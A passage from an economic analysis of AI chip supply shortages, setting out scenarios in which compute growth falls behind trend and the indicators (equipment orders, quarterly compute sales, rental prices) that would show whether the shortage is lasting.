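Some forecasters treat a shortage as a temporary departure from the trend. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, supply catches up, and prices fall again. This happened after 2023, when TSMC expanded advanced packaging and H100 rental prices fell. The factories due to open in 2027 and 2028 could have the same effect.

Others expect shortages to recur because chip factories take years to build. If demand triples every year and a factory takes three years to build, demand will be 27 times as large when the factory opens as when it was planned. Few manufacturers would build for that much growth. The recovery after 2023 is also weak evidence about the current shortage, because it depended on packaging plants, which are much quicker to build than wafer factories.

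A temporary shortage can cause a permanent delay. After two years like the one in the example, compute has grown 6.25-fold instead of 20-fold. To get back to the trend in another two years, it would have to grow eightfold a year, faster than the sixfold growth in computing power sold in 2023. The table shows four possible recoveries for a developer whose share of the supply stays the same.

| After two years of shortage | Growth in compute over four years | Behind trend |
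|---|---|---|
| Supply catches up completely | 400-fold | 0 |
| Growth returns to 4.5-fold a year | 125-fold | 9 months |
| Growth stays at 2.5-fold | 39-fold | 19 months |
| Growth falls to 1.7-fold, as Dean expected after 2027 | 18-fold | 25 months |

The second row is the most that supporters of the delay view can reasonably claim, and even that requires supply to grow faster than the 3.3-fold average since 2022. The third row is a more natural assumption for the next year or two because it continues the current rate. The last row becomes plausible once AI companies are using most of the advanced wafers.

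A lasting shortage would also change budgets. If chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year, total spending can grow only 1.7-fold a year before prices rise above the trend, and if supply grows 1.7-fold, spending can grow only 14%. Developers would then either pay chipmakers and cloud companies ever more per FLOP or increase their budgets more slowly. A forecast is therefore unlikely to be right if it combines tripling budgets with ten years of slow supply growth.

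### What to watch

Orders for chipmaking machines should give the earliest evidence. Epoch AI estimates that delivery takes 12 to 18 months and that the whole process, including installation and reaching good yields, takes about two years. A large rise in orders in 2026 and 2027 would therefore mean more wafers in 2028 and 2029. If manufacturers wanted more EUV machines but couldn't get them, that would support Europe 2031's forecast of a lasting slowdown.

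The computing power sold each quarter is the most direct measure. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it was growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth picks up in 2028, when most of the output from the new factories arrives, the shortage will mainly have caused a delay. If growth falls towards 1.7-fold even with those factories running, supply has become a long-term limit. However, growth that comes only from taking more wafers from phone makers would not count as a recovery.

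Prices on long rental contracts show whether buyers expect the chip shortage to ease. In late 2026, IREN's five-year price was still far below its price for a shorter term. If five-year prices rose towards short-term ones, that would mean buyers had stopped expecting the shortage to ease.

Rents could fall because supply had caught up or because AI companies were earning less and needed fewer chips. If rents fell while chip sales kept growing quickly, the likely cause would be new supply. If rents and sales growth fell together, the likely cause would be weaker demand, and manufacturers might cut their investment as they did before the current shortage.
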